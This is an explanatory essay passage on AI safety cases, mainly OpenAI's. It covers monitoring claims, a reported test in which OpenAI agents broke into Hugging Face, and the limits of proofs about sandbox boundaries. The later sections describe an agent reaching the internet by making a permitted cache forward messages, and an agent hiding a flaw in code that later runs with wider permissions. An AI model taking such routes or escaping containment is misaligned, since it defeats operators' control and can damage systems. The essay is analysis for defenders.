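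The evidence falls under alignment training, containment and monitoring, and includes reviews of training data, attempts to break out of the sandbox, and systems that look for misbehaviour during the run. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language report by 卜, describes how OpenAI wants people to check the argument. A colleague writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws, and any senior leader reviewing the case can veto the run. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, OpenAI must start a plan to pause every affected run. These rules are sensible for any safety case, but none of the evidence in these accounts is a proof about a network.

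By November, OpenAI was using safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection and training without live internet access. It concludes from the July incident, in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, that sandboxing alone is not enough. Outside assessors now examine some of the claims. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four that Apollo Research will assess:

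- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not elicit it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

All four are empirical claims. The last matters most for future behaviour, and it depends on the model's written reasoning revealing its intentions. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed making reliable monitoring the first threshold developers must meet before building more powerful systems (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026).

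### What a proved boundary supports

Proofs can support containment more than OpenAI's other two kinds of evidence, because a sandbox is ordinary software with explicit rules. Suppose an engineer proves that an agent can write files only to one folder, whatever the model does. The proof supports the claim that the agent won't alter files elsewhere, as long as the agent has no other way to act and the software that runs matches the software in the proof.

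Other services can break the first condition. If the sandbox allows connections only to an internet cache, but the agent can make the cache forward messages, the agent can reach the internet without violating the sandbox's specification. An assume-guarantee argument therefore needs a separate contract for the cache. OpenAI's guidelines recommend attacking every service that a model can access during training, such as the internet cache.

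The proof also doesn't establish that what passes through the boundary is harmless. The agent may write a program with a hidden flaw to its permitted folder. If an engineer later runs that program on a server with wider permissions, it can alter files that the agent couldn't reach. Extending the proof to that server would require a specification of what the program may do there. If a second language model reviewed the code instead, the argument would again depend on a network that had been tested but not verified.

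A safety case for such an agent could therefore mark "the agent writes only to this folder" as proved. It would need separate evidence for "the files in this folder are safe to use". If the agent writes software, most of the risk may come from using those files.
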